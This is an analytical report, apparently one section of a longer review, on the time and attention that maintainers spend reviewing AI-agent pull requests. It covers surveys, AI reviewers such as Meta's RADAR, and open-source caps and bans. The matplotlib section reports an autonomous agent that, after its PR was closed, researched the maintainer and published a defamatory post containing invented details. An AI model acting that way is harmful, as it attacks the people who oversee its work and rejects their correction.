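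Some of the gain may come from the choice of PRs. The tool can use this material only when it finds a close match in the project's history, and work that resembles earlier work may be easier to review. It found a match for 875 reviews, while the control group had 7,777 reviews. Atlassian's offline tests, which compared the same cases with and without the extra material, also suggested a gain, but most were too small to be conclusive, and only one of 12 comparisons reached statistical significance.

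Atlassian also tried using past PRs from other repositories, which gave the tool more matches but no statistically significant improvement. The borrowed examples referred to files, classes and frameworks that the project under review didn't have, and they made the review worse in one of the cases Atlassian examined. The tool now uses only a project's own history.

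## What reviewing agent pull requests costs in time and attention

When a pull request is closed, the main loss is the reviewer's effort. Reading the change takes minutes or hours and interrupts other work, and reading many in a day is tiring. Meanwhile, the author and anyone who needs the change have to wait. Reviewers also explain faults at length so that the author will avoid them next time, and that effort is wasted if the author just pastes the explanation into an agent.

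Waiting time is easy to measure from timestamps, but direct timings of people reading agent PRs are scarce. Microsoft's figure of 30 to 60 minutes to review a complex PR in dotnet/runtime is one engineer's estimate. Most other evidence on effort comes from asking reviewers.

### What developers say has grown

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at a large, unnamed software company. Three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft. Most interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, while the survey went to a random sample of people who had recently commented on a pull request. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review.

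Respondents who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding compared their experience then and now:

| Experience | Happens at least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PR was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
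| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The author's changes did not address the comments | 14% | 24% | 31% |

Keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Reviewing left 56% more mentally drained than before, and 62% felt it gave them fewer chances to mentor. One interviewee no longer felt like a teacher of engineers, only "a pass through back to these LLMs".

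These answers rely on memory. Only 9% of the people invited took part, so developers with complaints may be overrepresented. But respondents also reported improvements, shown in the last two rows of the table, which suggests that they were not just complaining about everything.

The interviews and the survey differ on whether agents repeat their mistakes. One interviewee had blocked a PR and received a very similar one a month later, because the agent had no information about the first. In the survey, more people said repeated mistakes had become rarer (32%) than more common (24%). Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy reviewers, some of whom work on older code that AI handles badly, may see more of the problem. At least some of these reviewers' rejections took up their time without teaching the agent anything.

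The remedies that developers rated most helpful move work from the reviewer to the author. When asked for the two best, 27% of developers chose having authors review their own PRs before submitting them, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context on what the author intended. Another 19% chose writing down unwritten knowledge about the codebase, much as the .NET team did in its instruction files. Only 3% chose meetings or messages about review culture. Some remedies may score low because few people have tried them. Training sessions got 10%, but only 12% of respondents had used them or seen them used. Nobody has measured whether any of these remedies saved time.

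### Which agent PRs reviewers are willing to read

A second survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), examined how reviewers decide where to spend their effort. It covered 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written PRs. The researchers had email addresses for about 3,900 developers and also advertised on LinkedIn, so the respondents are a small, self-selected group.

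Few respondents treated AI authorship as a reason to refuse a PR. If a newcomer appeared to have sent unedited AI output, 12.6% would close the PR, while 55.6% would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change. Before starting a detailed review, 66.5% wanted the tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reasons to postpone or skip a review were a vague or generic description (64.9%), a very large change that the author had not split (51.0%), and missing tests (51.0%).

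Authorship still affected how much explanation reviewers wanted. Rahman and colleagues asked how likely people were to accept, without further explanation, a change that passed CI. For a refactor, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52.3% were likely to accept a person's version and 19.7% an AI's. The figures were 85.4% and 66.9% for documentation, and both were below 10% for security-sensitive code. The question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation, so these gaps probably overstate the effect of authorship.

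Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work a PR leaves to its reviewer when it looks finished but its purpose, limits, testing or future owner is unclear. Suppose an agent refactors 40 files, the tests pass and the description reads well. The reviewer still has to find out whether any behaviour changed and who will fix the code if it breaks. One respondent called it unfair "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

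Some reviewers respond by explaining less. Among 195 people who described how their communication had changed, 27.7% mentioned a more direct or transactional tone. One had stopped writing long explanations for PRs that looked like unedited AI output, and another now sent a single checklist. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which also surveyed 239 people, asked them to rank eight review activities from most time-consuming (1) to least (8). Writing feedback averaged 5.25 for human PRs and 6.06 for AI-written ones. The ranks are relative, so reviewers may spend just as long writing feedback on AI-written PRs and longer on other activities. But if they are writing less feedback, they are leaving out the part of a review that is most useful for improving agents.

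### What timestamps and comment counts measure

The most detailed record of review load comes from a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged PRs per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 of the company's PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of PRs rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

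| Share of PRs with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. These figures imply that the company made about three times as many merge decisions as before, but only about 1.7 times as many PRs received written human feedback. Someone collecting training data there would have gained many more merge-or-reject labels than written explanations.

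PRs that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other PRs of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew 9% more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. The AI-written PRs may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture, so He and colleagues treat these results as correlations.

Public projects show the opposite pattern. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agent PRs merged faster than human ones at every stage of a project's development. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, agent PRs also spent less time in review, and 50.2% received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human PRs. Self-review probably explains much of the difference between public projects and the company. The PR's author was the only human reviewer for 40.1% of agent PRs, compared with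 21.5% of human PRs. Developers who approve their own agent's work don't have to wait for a colleague.

Waiting time can rise even as reviewers do less. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent PRs in the AIDev archive. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the median time from the opening of a PR to the review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Inline comments fell from 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest, and the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The PRs presumably spent most of the extra hours in a queue.

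Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had grown used to agents' code and were checking it less carefully. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and they did not measure code quality separately. The approval rate for human PRs in the same projects fell over the same months, which rules out reviewers becoming more lenient in general but fits both explanations.

Comment counts are also a poor measure of attention. On human PRs, 93.6% of human comments review the code directly, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). On agent PRs, a far larger share are instructions to the agent, and an instruction like "run the tests again" takes a few seconds to write. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses human comments per thousand changed lines as a proxy for attention in open-source AI research projects,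 and finds that this rate is falling. But the proxy can't distinguish someone who reads every line and finds nothing wrong from someone who never opens the file, because neither leaves a comment.

Timestamps don't show how much attention a reviewer gave a PR. If one maintainer reads a PR for 40 minutes and closes it without comment, while another ignores a PR for two days and closes it after a glance, the timestamps would make the second PR look like more work. A survey might show that the first maintainer felt tired, but not which PR tired them. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that uses a webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looks at and for how long. Measuring attention directly would take a tool like this, but so far it is a demonstration, with no results on how much attention agent PRs take.

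### Predicting the cost before anyone reads the PR

If maintainers could tell in advance which PRs would take the most work, they could ask the author to split or explain those first. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) tries to predict review effort from information available when an agent opens a PR, such as the size of the change and the types of file. Its model separates high-effort from low-effort PRs well, with an AUC of 0.96. Effort may be easier to predict for agent PRs than for human ones, because agent PRs tend either to merge at once or to go through repeated failed attempts.

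*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) measures effort by the number of comments and reviews. A PR that everyone ignores therefore counts as low-effort, and a model trained on such data partly learns which PRs attract discussion. The paper also predicts time to merge, but less successfully than the number of comments, because delays depend on things like queues and release dates. Its comment predictions depend mostly on how much code a PR changes and how widely the changes are spread. Whether an agent wrote the PR is a poor predictor by itself.

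Neither model predicts how many minutes a PR will take to read, which a team would need to know to decide whether it is worth reviewing. A large, repetitive change may take five minutes to check, while a three-line change to a security rule may take an hour.

### When a closed PR saves more than it costs

Some closed PRs are worth the reviewer's time. Newman and colleagues' interviewees described using AI to try out designs quickly, and some teams now review the design and the code together in one PR. If the design turns out to be wrong, closing the PR may take less time and attention than writing and debating a design document would have.

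Microsoft counted 46 of the 253 closures in dotnet/runtime as valuable. Another 112 were expired or abandoned drafts, which probably took little review time; excluding them leaves 141. If each of those took an hour to review, the 46 valuable ones would have to save about three hours each to make up for the time spent on all 141. That seems possible, since Toub estimated that PR 120638 alone saved several hours.

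Toub had asked for that PR and wanted the answer. Maintainers seldom get an answer they wanted from a stranger's PR, so closing it rarely saves them anything. Even PRs that a team wants can overload it, as with the nine that Toub started on one flight.

### Giving the routine part to an AI reviewer

AI reviewers could save people time and attention by checking PRs before they do, or instead of them. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of developers had used AI for review, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet those who used it had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't.

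The most likely explanation is that people turn to AI because they already have too many reviews, as several interviewees had. Total review time can also rise even when each review is faster, if the number of PRs grows enough. If AI cuts a review from 30 minutes to 24 while the number of PRs rises from 10 to 20 a week, the weekly total rises from five hours to eight. The AI's comments also create work. 53% of respondents found them too long or complex at least half the time, and 28% found them difficult or slow to verify that often.

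Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, looked for the effect in public projects. GitHub released a preview of its Copilot code reviewer in February 2025, and maintainers started using it at different times. The researchers followed 689 maintainers who adopted the reviewer and 1,902 who did not, across 3,937 Python projects, from March 2024 to February 2026. They treated these differences in timing as a natural experiment, comparing the change in each adopter's workload with the change over the same months among maintainers who had not yet adopted the tool.

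After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more PRs, with 14% more review comments on each. Submissions from people jumped in the first month, then fell below the level of the comparison group, while submissions from bots kept growing. Xu and colleagues suggest that quick, predictable feedback encourages people to submit more. The increase in reviewing amounts to only about one extra PR every four months, because a typical maintainer in the data reviewed just one or two PRs a month.

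Part of the first-month jump may come from the method. A maintainer counts as an adopter from the month Copilot first reviews one of their PRs, so that month always has at least one PR. Xu and colleagues leave out that first PR, but busy months usually contain others.

Human PRs that Copilot had reviewed merged slightly faster, with a 4% higher chance of merging at any given moment than PRs it had not reviewed. For bot PRs that Copilot had reviewed, the chance was 21.5% lower. The comparison group combines human and bot PRs, so this gap may exist because bot PRs merge more slowly whether or not an AI reviews them. Most of these bots are also simple programs that follow fixed rules. Coding agents' own accounts produced only 1.7% of the PRs, and the study counts an agent PR sent from a developer's account as human. The study is therefore better evidence about AI review in general than about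 the time and attention that agent PRs take.

Meta lets software approve some code changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. It first excludes certain kinds of code, then uses a model to estimate the risk that a change will cause a failure in production. A language model reviews the remaining changes and approves one only if it finds no warning signs and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. People review every change that RADAR doesn't approve. Typical approved changes include removing unused code, changing formatting and adding tests.

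RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Their median review time was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed, and they were a third as likely to be reverted. RADAR picks the safest changes, so the low revert rate doesn't show that it reviews as well as a person would. But the rate does suggest that a company can relieve reviewers of a lot of routine work without an obvious rise in faults. Similarly, at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of reverts declined slightly as AI took over much of the reviewing.

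### What an AI reviewer's verdict leaves out

An AI reviewer can comment on every PR, but its verdicts would be an unreliable substitute for the missing human reasons as feedback for agents. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), from Meta, finds that existing AI reviewers comment too much on style and too little on correctness and security.

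AI reviewers can also report faults that don't exist. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), two AI models received Copilot's review comments on five PRs without defects. Each model made unnecessary changes to the code in 12 of 15 runs. A team that logged those changes as corrections would teach its agent to avoid code that was fine.

Better models may fix both problems, but even an accurate AI reviewer's verdict would differ from a maintainer's decision. Toub closed PR 120638 because .NET accepted the odd patterns on purpose. An AI reviewer could have noticed the same tests and guessed that the behaviour was intentional, but only the maintainers could decide whether to keep it. At best, an AI reviewer can use the code and whatever the maintainers have written down to predict what they want, and it won't have to maintain the result.

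Checking those predictions requires new human decisions, which become rarer with automation. Before RADAR can merge changes from one of Meta's automated editing tasks, that task must have a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. Once software approves most of a task's changes, people review fewer of them, so a low rejection rate may only reflect the lack of human review. Sending a random sample of the approved changes to human reviewers would show whether people still agree with the software.

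## Open-source projects that limit agent pull requests

Meta controls who can change its code and which changes can be approved by software, but open-source projects usually let anyone open a PR, so their reviewers can't control how much work arrives. In 2026, many projects began to cap the number of PRs, restrict who could send them, or refuse outside code altogether.

### Apache DataFusion's backlog

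Apache DataFusion is an open-source query engine, the software that computes answers to database queries. Andrew Lamb, one of its maintainers, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026) that the project had about 300 open PRs in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first PR there each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 PRs in under three hours, and several sent PRs to more than 20 repositories within 30 days. Lamb concludes that most new PRs came from short prompts and had little human review. The timing can't prove this, but 12 PRs in under three hours leaves an average of less than 15 minutes for each.

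The new PRs also delayed work for long-time contributors. In October, Lamb (2026) wrote in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that existing contributors often waited weeks for a review. Comments on newcomers' PRs, however, often got replies within minutes that looked like unedited AI output. Lamb learned little from these exchanges and doubted that the newcomers did either.

Apache DataFusion now limits people without write access to three open PRs at a time, not counting drafts. Lamb's reason is that the limit makes contributors choose the changes that matter most to them and explain the choice, which helps maintainers decide what to review. According to the project's contributor guide, anyone at the limit has to wait for a merge or close a PR before opening another.

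The maintainers also added a rule against PRs from agents working without meaningful human oversight and began closing such PRs sooner. A script now labels "prolific authors", who probably put little effort into each of their many PRs. If these authors don't answer review comments or reply with unedited agent output, the maintainers close their PRs much more readily than before. Lamb had always been reluctant to close PRs but came to see such contributors as "effectively stealing my attention".

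DataFusion also changed where it runs CI tests. On some days in the autumn, test jobs waited more than seven hours to start. Most tests for an outside PR now run in the contributor's own copy of the project, called a fork, and use the contributor's allowance of computing time. Waits in the main project fell to minutes.

But the backlog was still growing when Lamb wrote on 1 December. It might have grown faster without the new rules, but we have no comparison to test this. A cap on each person also can't contain a backlog that comes from many people, since 167 accounts with three open PRs each add up to more than 500. GitHub counts drafts as open, so turning a PR into a draft doesn't reduce the total.

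Lamb also began to use GitHub's "Request changes" verdict far more often, even on PRs that someone else had already approved. In one case Lamb asked the author to read the long code comments and put them in their own words, and the change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another PR shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191. In a third case, several PRs from different authors each added a special case to how DataFusion plans subqueries (queries inside other queries). Each patch introduced bugs that gave wrong results, so the maintainers stopped accepting such patches and started on a general design. A critic trained on those PRs one at a time could easily miss that their shared approach was the problem.

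### GitHub's limits

DataFusion's cap has the same terms as a setting that GitHub (2026) released on 17 June. A project limits how many PRs each person without write access can have open at once, and can exempt people it trusts. PRs that an agent opens for someone count towards that person's limit. Since August, an organisation has been able to set one limit for all its repositories, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

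Developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month on GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by June 2026. GitHub gives these figures to explain why it introduced limits, but has no numbers on whether the limits work. Instead, it quotes satisfied maintainers such as Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, who credits the cap with making the team want to review pull requests again.

SciPy, a library for scientific computing, set its cap on open pull requests at seven to leave room for regular contributors without write access. In *SciPy limit the number of open PRs*, Evgeni reports that the cap caused no real friction but brought no significant benefit either, perhaps because SciPy's problem wasn't acute. Evgeni had also found another project's limit of one PR unwelcoming. MapServer's *Limit open pull requests from users without write access* (2026) shows that the mapping software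 project chose a limit of three, from an allowed range of 1 to 1,000.

A cap in one project doesn't stop an account from sending a single PR to each of several hundred projects. GitHub said in June that it was exploring controls that apply across repositories. It also planned to let contributors bypass a limit automatically if, for instance, the project had already merged one of their PRs.

### Disclosure, vouching and refusal

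The game engine Godot bans autonomous agents from its repository and restricts other uses of AI. Godot (2026) announced that people must write all substantial code themselves and disclose any use of AI in writing the rest. AI may help with menial work such as code completion. Anyone with three or fewer merged PRs needs permission before adding a feature or reorganising much code. The ban on agents was already in force, but Godot presented most of the other rules as changes it would make shortly.

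Maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, instead vet contributors before reviewing their code. Newcomers describe the change they want to make in their own words, and a maintainer can then vouch for them. Software automatically closes PRs from anyone without this approval, and the system was still in use in May 2026, according to Ghostty. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, released the tool for other projects to use. Willison (2026) notes in *Vouch* that contributors can also "denounce" someone, which blocks that person. The system is more a test of trust than a ban on AI, since many of Ghostty's maintainers use AI every day.

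tldraw, which makes software for building drawing apps, announced in January 2026 that it would automatically close all outside PRs. It was still refusing contributions in July, according to tldraw. Its founder, Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, traces some of the bad PRs to Ruiz's own AI script, which turned hurried notes into polished bug reports. When a note was too vague, the script sometimes described a bug that didn't exist. Outsiders' agents then wrote fixes for the imaginary bugs. Ruiz would have discarded those reports after reading them, but an outsider couldn't tell them from serious ones. The closed PRs therefore say at least as much about the task as about the agents.

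OpenAI made a similar change to the Codex repository in January and now closes uninvited PRs without review. The browser project Ladybird stopped taking public PRs in June and closed all the existing ones. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) quotes Ladybird's founder, Andreas Kling, as saying that a large patch used to imply large effort, which was a reasonable sign of good faith. Kling also feared that an attacker could slip a hidden vulnerability into the browser. Documenso's *Why We're Pausing External Pull Requests* (2026) likewise gives security as the reason for refusing most outside code.

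### The matplotlib case

Explaining a refusal can also cause harm that doesn't appear in review times. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, on 11 February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, who had closed its PR. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run autonomous agents on their own computers.

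Shambaugh had closed the PR, briefly explaining that the issue was for human contributors. The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and published a blog post that blamed the closure on prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. Shambaugh (2026) says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post also presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh had to answer it in public and worried that employers, or AI tools working for them, might find it later. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side.

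The anonymous operator came forward later that month and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication. Shambaugh believes this account. The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, and the operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared. The agent's GitHub account is no longer active.

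The agent did not treat the explanation as a correction. Its second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), described the closure as gatekeeping and listed more open-source contributions among the agent's next steps. The agent later apologised but continued to open PRs elsewhere. Closing the PR without an explanation might have given the agent less to attack, but the agent could also have invented a motive for the closure. One case isn't enough to tell which response is safer.

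The explanation was also incomplete as feedback on the code, because the reason given at closure concerned only the sender. The maintainers had reserved the issue for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up and measuring the possible speed gain than making the change would have taken. After further discussion, they decided that the improvement depended too much on the particular machine to be worth having, and they would have refused the same code from a person.

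### Whether a maintainer owes a reason

Lamb used to follow the golden rule in reviews because contributors who had learned DataFusion, the Rust programming language and the project's procedures had shown commitment, and the project owed them a careful reply. A PR from a one-sentence prompt doesn't show that commitment. For low-effort AI submissions, Ghostty's policy accordingly states that its author has "no human obligation to help you".

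A maintainer's reply may also teach nobody. Godot's reviewers put up with tedious work partly because it trains future maintainers, and the project calls it demoralising when the feedback goes to a machine instead. The .NET team's notes did change Copilot's later work, so Godot overstates its case when it claims that language models can't learn from specific feedback. But the .NET team controlled Copilot's instructions, and a maintainer doesn't control a stranger's agent. If the stranger only pastes comments into the agent, the maintainer could get the same result faster by using one directly. Replying also takes time that the maintainer could spend on contributors who would learn from the feedback.

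Closing PRs without review treats serious newcomers the same as careless ones. The note-taking app Joplin does this with all PRs from new contributors. In the thread *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, a self-described experienced developer says they put a lot of time into two improvements to the web clipper, but the project closed both PRs at once. They were considering keeping the changes in their own version of Joplin. A project that loses such people also loses future reviewers, who are already scarce.

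A short reason for closing a PR can help the contributor write one that gets merged. Years before tldraw refused outside PRs, Ruiz sent a PR adding new arrowheads to Excalidraw, another drawing project. The maintainers closed it the next day and pointed to their rule that contributors should discuss an issue first. Ruiz joined the discussion, worked through several designs and wrote a new PR, which the maintainers merged.

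If a PR is rejected without a stated reason, the same change is also more likely to be submitted again. The issue may still be open, and the next agent has no record of why the last attempt failed, as with the blocked PR that came back to one of the interviewed developers. A public explanation can help readers other than the PR's author, and Shambaugh wrote a longer reply in the matplotlib thread mainly for future agents that might read it. Nobody appears to have measured how often agents read such explanations before opening a PR, so this benefit is unconfirmed.

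Until at least February 2026, Apache DataFusion's guide asked reviewers to give a rationale and an alternative with every objection, because a bare refusal is frustrating. But it also warned that large PRs might never get a review if their authors didn't seem to understand them.

Both sides would help a beginner who is trying to learn, and Ghostty's maintainers promise to in their policy. But beginners are hard to recognise, because a polished PR no longer shows how much its author understands. Maintainers can still give a reason for a rejection without doing a full review. Reviewing 500 PRs at 30 minutes each would take 250 hours, while choosing a reason from a list, at ten seconds each, would take under an hour and a half. Lack of time is therefore a weak argument against giving a one-line reason, even though it is a strong argument against owing everyone a review.

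### Preset reasons and earlier checks

DataFusion already automates some explanations. If a PR has had no activity for 14 days and has failing tests, a conflict with newer code or unanswered change requests, software turns it into a draft and comments with the reason. The author can then fix the problems and ask for another review. This takes no reviewer time, but it only works for problems that software can detect, so a person still has to say when a feature is unwanted or a design is wrong.

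Contributors can learn from a published rule why a PR would be rejected before they send it. Shigeoka reports that after OpenAI restricted PRs to invited contributors, some outsiders filed feature requests instead and linked to code in their own copies of the project. By contrast, Joplin's pause surprised the developer with the web clipper improvements, who found the announcement by accident.

Two contributors to the Joplin discussion suggested that an AI reviewer check new PRs before the maintainer does, and one wanted volunteers to read them after the AI. The maintainer, Laurent, doubted this would work. He thought people who want a merged PR for their CV would have an AI write excuses for ignoring the findings, and would make any promise about AI use that the project asked for. Joplin does accept translations from newcomers, because CI can check the file and an AI reviewer can assess the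 wording.

AI checks can also give maintainers false confidence. Lamb has noticed more DataFusion maintainers approving PRs seemingly based only on an agent's approval, and thinks the code has suffered. Lamb's plan prioritizes PRs from people who use the software, previous contributors and established accounts, as well as PRs that other contributors have approved. This saves time, but Lamb admits that newcomers then struggle to build the record they need to get a review.

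### What limits do to the feedback

With fewer PRs, maintainers have more time for each and could use it to write explanations. A maintainer with ten hours a week can spend 15 minutes on each of 40 PRs, or 40 minutes on each of 15. Lamb's requests for changes show what a more careful review can achieve, but no project appears to have published figures on whether its reviewers wrote more after it introduced a cap.

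The same limits also produce closures that have little to do with the code:

| Why the PR closed | What this shows about the code |
|---|---|
| The author never fixed the failing tests | It may be faulty, and the test log can help show why |
| The author ignored review comments | The comments may identify a fault |
| The author wanted room under the cap | The author preferred other changes |
| Nobody had vouched for the author | Nothing |
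| The project refuses all outside PRs | Nothing |

In the last case, an outsider's PR is certain to close, so the closure has a surprisal of zero bits, but it can still distort a merge rate. Suppose reviewers merge 60% of an agent's PRs, and then half of the projects it works with start refusing outsiders. If people keep sending PRs to all of them, the merge rate drops to 30% even though the agent writes the same code.

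A cap on open pull requests can raise an agent's merge rate without improving the agent, because someone with ten finished changes will probably submit the best three. If that person later closes one to make room for another, the public record will show another PR closed by its author, often with no reason given. Preset reasons would make the different kinds of closure easier to tell apart, provided the list separates objections to the code from objections to the sender.

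Repository admins have been able to archive PRs since July, according to GitHub's *Repository admins can archive pull requests* (2026), so some closures will disappear from the public record. This will make the agents whose PRs are archived most often look better than they are.
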